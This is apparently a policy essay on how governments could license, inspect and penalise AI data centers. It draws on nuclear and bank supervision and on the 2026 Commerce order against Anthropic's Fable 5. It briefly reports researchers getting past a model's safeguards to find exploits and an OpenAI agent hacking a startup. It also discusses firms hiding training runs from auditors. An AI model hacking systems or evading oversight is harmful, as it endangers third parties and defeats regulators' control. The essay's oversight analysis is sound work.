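A companion review shows why access to private documents is useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the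 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable. Publishing a list of its best research shortcuts would speed up everyone else without improving safety. A public regulator could avoid the problem by reading the evidence in confidence and acting on it. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes mostly from what it publishes, and redactions limit that influence more than they would limit a regulator's.

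### Industries that live with inspectors

METR's autumn review took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant do that much work every 14 weeks, and they stay on site after finishing a report.

Federal rules require an American nuclear plant to give its resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors can watch a safety test, follow a repair or read the night shift's log without making an appointment. The plant's owner pays the regulator several million dollars a year in fees for each reactor.

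The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also long kept teams of examiners at the biggest ones. By law, they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Bank supervision is the closer model for AI, because bank examiners mostly check records and software, much of which is commercially secret.

On-site inspectors at nuclear plants and banks don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, although resident inspectors had been on site for years. About 65 examiners were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Being on site helps only if inspectors look in the right place and the operator keeps honest records. Inspectors at a data center would face the same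 problem, and a forbidden run can finish in much less time than the corrosion at Davis-Besse took.

### What the licensees get in return

Nuclear operators and banks accept this oversight partly because the law gives them benefits along with it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, currently at roughly $16 billion, and makes all operators share the larger claims. Federal law also gives the national regulator sole authority over radiation safety, so operators don't face separate safety rules in every state.

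Banks get federal insurance for their customers' deposits, which makes people willing to leave money with them, and they can borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. Their examinations are also confidential. A bank that gives its examiner a legally privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else, including its opponents in court.

The Accord gives AI companies nothing comparable, though they might well want it. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Congress has tried and failed to override state AI laws, so developers have to follow different rules in different states. A liability cap or a single national rulebook would be worth a great deal to them, and a government could offer either to companies that accept inspectors.

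The obvious objection is that fear of lawsuits is one of the few pressures on AI companies today. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that AI's harms can't be reduced without strong liability. Critics of Price-Anderson have long complained, similarly, that its liability cap is a subsidy and weakens the incentive to be careful. A government could partly address these concerns by withdrawing the protection from any operator that gave inspectors false records.

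The bargain was also easier for nuclear companies to accept. The US government held a monopoly on nuclear technology from 1946 until a 1954 law let companies use it under license, so every private reactor owner accepted federal supervision before building anything. AI companies already have their clusters, so accepting supervision would mean giving up some of their current freedom.

### Models and procedures, but not chips

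A licensed facility would need someone to count its chips, match the hours they ran to declared jobs and confirm that no other jobs ran. No AI developer or cloud provider has publicly agreed to let an outside body do this at an American data center.

METR came closest, because Anthropic showed it data on training computation. But METR was estimating the pace of research and had no reason to search for hidden training runs. Anthropic supplied the data, and a company that wanted to conceal a cluster could omit that cluster from the data. METR also had no instruments in the data centers, many of which belong to Amazon, Google and other landlords.

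Cloud companies do let outsiders into their data centers for other purposes. Auditors routinely visit to certify physical security. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, because banks store data with the company. The examiners could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away. European financial regulators went further in November 2025, when they classed the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical suppliers to finance, which subjects them to on-site inspection.

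The government inspectors who already enter commercial cloud sites check whether a bank's systems would survive a failure or an attack. They have no mandate to ask whether a customer is training a frontier model, but their access weakens any claim that such inspections would ruin the business. Operators in the Persian Gulf have also accepted security and reporting conditions to get American chips. The remaining obstacle is mostly that inspecting workloads would reveal the secrets of both the developer and its customers.

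The companies may come to need such checks themselves. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company that slowed down would want evidence that its rivals had done the same, and an auditor who checks only each company's internal controls can't provide it.

The auditors due by December 31 could start to fill this gap without new technology. Each could compare its client's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use with the client's recorded training runs, and certify the total computation for the year. The estimate would be far too rough to enforce MIRI's limits, but it might expose an unrecorded run on the scale of Grok 4's. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so their auditors would also need Amazon and Microsoft to share their records.

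## 2026: whether a government would revoke a large data center's license

If an auditor found an unrecorded training run, the government would have to decide whether to close the site. Revoking the license is the heaviest penalty in most licensing proposals, but it deters licensees only if they expect the government to do it. That is doubtful for the largest sites, because closing one would hurt the owner, the customers whose services run there, and the lenders who financed the building. It might also hurt the government, if its agencies are customers.

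### When the threat is believable

A government has good reason to revoke a data center's license when doing so would prevent more harm than the closure would cause the state. The harm from closure includes lost services, losses at banks and pension funds, weaker military systems and any compensation. The harm prevented is much harder to estimate, especially if the dangerous model doesn't exist yet.

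The threat of revoking a license is weaker if violations are discovered only after the fact. Suppose inspectors discover in June that a company finished a forbidden training run in May. The company already has the weights and may have copied them elsewhere, so closing the site would only prevent later runs there and warn other licensees. The government might settle for a fine, and the company can foresee that in April, when it decides whether to start the run. The warning is worth more if there are many licensees, so a government with 99 licensed sites has more reason to close one as a warning than a government with two.

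A licensee would compare its gain from cheating with the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of revocation × loss from revocation

Suppose closure would cost a company $20 billion, inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten, and the company thinks the government would revoke the license for one in ten of the violations caught. The expected penalty is $1.8 billion. That is enough to deter a violation worth $1 billion but not one worth $5 billion, for which the chance of revocation would have to exceed about 28%. A model that put the company far ahead of its rivals could be worth more than the site itself. In that case, the threat of losing the site would not deter the company, and the government would have to physically stop the training run or threaten the executives with prison.

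Even a short closure is expensive for the licensee. If a site costs $40 billion and 60% of that pays for chips that last five years, the chips lose $4.8 billion of value a year, or about $13 million a day. Three idle months would waste about $1.2 billion in chip depreciation, before counting lost revenue and interest. By comparison, the minimum penalty in Senator Warner's model bill is $100,000 a day. A regulator can therefore hurt a licensee badly without revoking its license. But the public loses the use of the chips too, so pressure on the regulator to reopen the site would grow every day.

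### The order of June 12, 2026

The closest recent test of whether a government would revoke a data center's license came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defending computer systems.

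Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Under a licensing regime, regulators would depend on data center operators to report their customers. The episode is a small sign that a financial stake in a customer, like Amazon's in Anthropic, doesn't always stop an operator from reporting it.

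The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, giving the government's case, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

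Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the government's standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that the technique gave attackers nothing new, but the government has not published its own assessment.

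### A contested legal basis

Commerce relied on two provisions of export control law. One lets it tell a company privately that it needs a license for exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. The other authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Lawyers doubted that either provision authorized such a broad order. The first concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to software was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act would give the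 department power to control remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against a possible defense based on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Under this defense, access to Fable 5 might amount to access to the technology if foreign users could extract the model's abilities that way. The essay responds that software users can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

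On June 18, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the order and its criteria for lifting it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also questioned whether the department had followed the public notice process the law requires for emerging technologies. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

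On June 26, Commerce let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Commerce's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

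### Why Anthropic obeyed, and what the order did not test

Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A formal order succeeded within hours despite its doubtful legal basis, and the criminal penalties surely helped. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have blocked the listing. A company that depends on investors can't easily defy the government for the months or years a court case takes.

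So large AI companies will probably obey a direct order, and a government can issue one very quickly. But the Fable 5 order is much weaker evidence that a government would accept the consequences of closing a data center. No data center shut down, the chips that had served Fable 5 could run other models, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed online throughout. Even so, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Closing Colossus 2 would be a far bigger shock to the industry.

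Companies may also doubt that the government would treat them alike. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A licensee on better terms with the White House might expect the government to be more patient with it.

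Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it needed no review by other departments and that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". His warning makes the threat of another order more believable, but that threat is a poor deterrent if companies can't tell what conduct would trigger one.

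### Colossus 2's turbines

Four days after the Anthropic order, the same administration went to court to protect a data center. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI in April, alleging that the company had installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power Colossus 2. By April there were at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, about 40% of what Colossus 2 draws.

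The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit (Coleman, 2026, *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*). The department argued that losing the power supply would threaten national security, because xAI's Grok was one of only three AI models that could support critical military operations and had helped US forces select thousands of targets in the war in Iran. The department was not prosecuting xAI. It claimed that the government may decide not to enforce the law in a particular case and may also stop private citizens from enforcing it.

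The court refused the government's request on October 19 and xAI's own on October 30, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year, but the judge held that the regulator's position did not bind the court. Her ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't order the turbines switched off. The NAACP is asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each turbine as one violation, penalties could reach $3.4 million a day, about a quarter of the daily chip depreciation at the $40 billion site.

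This case is the strongest evidence that a threat to revoke a license would not be credible. The government tried to protect the site from an air pollution dispute that threatened only part of its power supply. A licensing agency that answers to the same president might never propose closing the site. Revocation would be more credible if the law let courts act on a complaint from an outside party, as the Clean Air Act does. A license could also require any military or emergency service at the site to have a tested backup at another operator's site, so that the government could close one without losing the service.

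### Reactors and banks

Governments have closed important facilities before. On March 31, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both working reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Each reactor could produce more than 1,000 megawatts. The company kept its license, but it had to replace managers and retrain staff, and neither reactor restarted until 1989.

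The commission had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Less than a year after Chernobyl, everyone understood what a reactor accident could do, and other power plants could supply the region's electricity. AI developers disagree about how dangerous a forbidden training run would be, and other data centers may have little spare capacity.

Regulators in several countries permanently closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) on July 5, 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud. The bank had about $20 billion in assets and operated in some 70 countries. Regulators closed it even though this hurt innocent customers. The council of Scotland's Western Isles lost £23 million, and liquidators spent about two decades recovering most of the creditors' money. But the regulators had received warnings for more than a year, and BCCI was not important enough to bring down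 other banks.

HSBC was more than a hundred times as large. In 2012 it admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its American bank. It paid $1.9 billion, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank reformed. A criminal conviction could have led to HSBC losing its American banking license. Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge HSBC, partly because they feared damaging the financial system.

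A single data center is closer in size to BCCI, though its owner may be closer to HSBC. A threat to revoke one site's license is therefore more believable than a threat to revoke every license that Google or Amazon holds, so a licensing law should probably license each site separately and limit how much of an essential service any one site may carry.

### AI debt as a reason for leniency

Borrowing makes data center owners harder to punish. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the largest cloud companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were on track to issue over $300 billion that year. Companies also finance sites through separate legal entities, which raise money from investors and private lenders and own little besides the data center. If the site closes, the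 entity has no other business to repay its loans from.

The losses could spread to people who never lent to a data center. The Bank of England estimated in *All chips in!* (2025) that AI stocks made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In July 2026 the Bank warned that AI valuations had become more stretched and weaknesses in private credit more pronounced, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). In November the Bank added that AI financing had become complex and opaque, which makes it harder to predict who would lose money if a large site closed.

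The direct loss from one closure would still be modest. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, less than a sixth of the bonds the big cloud companies were expected to issue in 2026, and it holds perhaps 3% of the world's AI computing. A greater danger is that lenders would suddenly expect more closures and stop financing other sites. They would panic less if they had known when they made the loans that a breach could close a site. They could then have charged careless operators more or demanded their own audits, much as insurers inspect factories. If a regulator introduced revocation only after the loans were made, lenders would panic without having had the chance to take these precautions.

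### Moratoriums on new sites

Politicians have become more willing to restrict data centers, but mostly ones that haven't been built yet. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that paused data center construction for a year, the first statewide moratorium. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced bills for a pause. Only the bills in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor signed the bill. An industry lobbyist told them that the real worry was the precedent.

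U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers, and limiting the sites' effects on electricity bills and the environment. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as those above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

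The bill would let existing sites keep running but ban upgrades, which would gradually penalize owners as their chips became obsolete. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so that companies can't avoid the restrictions by building abroad.

Stopping construction is much easier politically than closing a working site. Neighbors who worry about noise, water and electricity bills benefit immediately, while the people who would have used the data center don't know it. When a working site closes, its customers notice the same day. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, opposed even a construction pause because he thought it would hand AI to China, and that argument would be stronger against a closure.

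The moratoriums do show that politicians will accept some cost to the industry. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to addressing systems already in operation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026 after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### Smaller penalties that a government would use

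A government can make its threats more believable by having penalties it could impose without much regret. The table applies several such penalties to the $40 billion site, assuming it has ten equal halls.

| Penalty | Cost to the licensee | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of one hall | $1.3 million a day in chip depreciation | Small if other halls have spare capacity |
| Suspension of the whole site | $13 million a day in chip depreciation | Severe |
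| Loss of a posted bond | For example, $2 billion at once | None directly |
| Transfer to another operator | Lost profits and perhaps part of the sale price | Short interruption if the new operator is ready |
| Revocation and closure | The site's value, less what the chips fetch when resold | Severe |

A regulator that can suspend a license hall by hall can increase the pressure gradually. It could close one hall after a false report, three if the company obstructs the investigation, and all ten after a forbidden run. Inspectors could easily confirm which halls were off. Banking has a precedent. When the French bank BNP Paribas admitted breaking US sanctions in 2014, New York's regulator suspended part of its dollar business for a year and gave customers about six months to prepare. The bank survived, though it also paid almost $9 billion.

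Gradual penalties would not stop a run in progress, because the nine halls still open could finish it. The emergency stop should therefore be separate from the punishment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor shut immediately and hold a hearing afterward. A law could similarly let an AI regulator close a whole site for, say, ten days on reasonable suspicion, and require a court's approval to extend the closure. At the example site, a mistaken ten-day stop would waste about $130 million in chip depreciation, a large sum but one that a government could afford to reimburse. Inspectors who know the owner can be compensated will hesitate less to order a stop.

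With a posted bond, the licensee instead deposits money before it opens the site and loses it after a proven breach. Taking the bond doesn't interrupt any service, so the government has little reason to be lenient. In the earlier example, a $20 billion loss that the government would impose one time in ten gave an expected penalty of $1.8 billion. A $2 billion bond that the government would take 95% of the time gives about $1.7 billion, which is nearly as strong a deterrent.

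Bonds have failed where regulators set them too low or accepted a company's own promise to pay. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring mined land, and some states let large companies do so with a promise backed only by their own finances. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI regulator should insist on cash or a guarantee from an unrelated bank. Even then, a company could choose to forfeit the bond and carry out a forbidden training run if it expected the model to earn much more than the bond was worth.

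### A new operator for the same machines

Transferring the data center to a new owner would punish the old one while keeping most services running. Bank regulators do this routinely. In September 2008 they seized Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Branches opened as usual the next morning, and depositors lost nothing, while shareholders lost nearly everything. Regulators can credibly threaten a bank's owners because they can seize the bank without hurting depositors.

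A data center would need similar preparation. The license could name a standby operator, require that operator to rehearse a takeover, and require the licensee to keep up-to-date instructions for running the power, cooling and network. Large banks already have to write plans for their own orderly failure. The government could also run the site itself for a few weeks, a temporary form of public ownership.

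Finding a suitable operator may be the hardest part. Few companies can run a site of this size, and most of them also develop AI. If Google took over a SpaceXAI data center, it would gain computing power and perhaps access to a rival's secrets, and the industry would become more concentrated. A specialist cloud company or an electric utility would have less of a conflict of interest but might lack the staff.

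The regulator's response should also depend on who was responsible. If a tenant carries out a forbidden training run without the operator's help, the regulator can expel the tenant and let the operator rent the chips to someone else. If the operator falsified the records, honest tenants should be able to stay under a new operator. In either case, the regulator would have to secure the forbidden model's weights before handing over the machines, or whoever gets the machines might also get the model.

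An owner whose site loses its license could also sell just the chips to other licensed facilities, since the chips would still work. Moving them might take months, but much of the computing capacity would then return to service. The public would therefore lose less from a revocation, which should make a government more willing to revoke a license.

### Compensation

Owners would probably sue, and the cost to the government would depend on why it closed the site. A company that loses its license for breaking the conditions has a weak claim to compensation, particularly if it accepted those conditions before building. The claim is much stronger if the company obeyed the rules and lost its site because the government changed its policy. If the example site's buildings last 20 years, the chips and buildings together would still have a book value of about $29 billion after two years.

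Germany's nuclear phase-out shows the legal risks of closing licensed plants in a hurry. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government took its oldest reactors offline within days and later brought forward the closing dates for others. Courts ruled that the first order against the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over the faster phase-out. Germany still closed the reactors, so the prospect of claims does not rule out closure, but skipping the hearing saved little time and weakened the government's position in court. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had the same weakness.

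A license can settle much of this in advance. It could rule out compensation after a proven breach, promise compensation under a fixed formula if the government closes a site for any other reason, and send disputes to a specialized court with a short deadline. The promised compensation would reassure lenders, and the government could still carry out a threat to revoke the license for a breach inexpensively.

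### Closing a site across borders

A company that uses data centers in several countries could send a model's weights abroad within minutes and continue there after losing one license. So regulators would have to suspend the company at all of its sites at about the same time, as the countries that closed the bank BCCI tried to do. BCCI had split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands so no single regulator saw the whole business. Abu Dhabi's rulers, who owned most of the bank and had been planning a rescue, protested when the other countries closed it.

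The Anthropic order took effect worldwide because the company is American and controls access to its models from the United States. A government has much less power over a foreign company's data center in another country. It can refuse to supply more chips, as the export rules allow, or impose sanctions, but only the host government can send police to switch off the power.

Under a treaty like MIRI's, the United States and China would each have to believe that the other would close one of its own best facilities if it broke the rules. The Justice Department's defense of Colossus 2 would not reassure Beijing. The two countries could agree in advance that if one refused to close an offending site, the other could reopen an equal amount of its own suspended capacity. This would give both a reason to act against violators, but in a dispute over whether a violation had occurred, it could leave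 two large sites running outside the rules.
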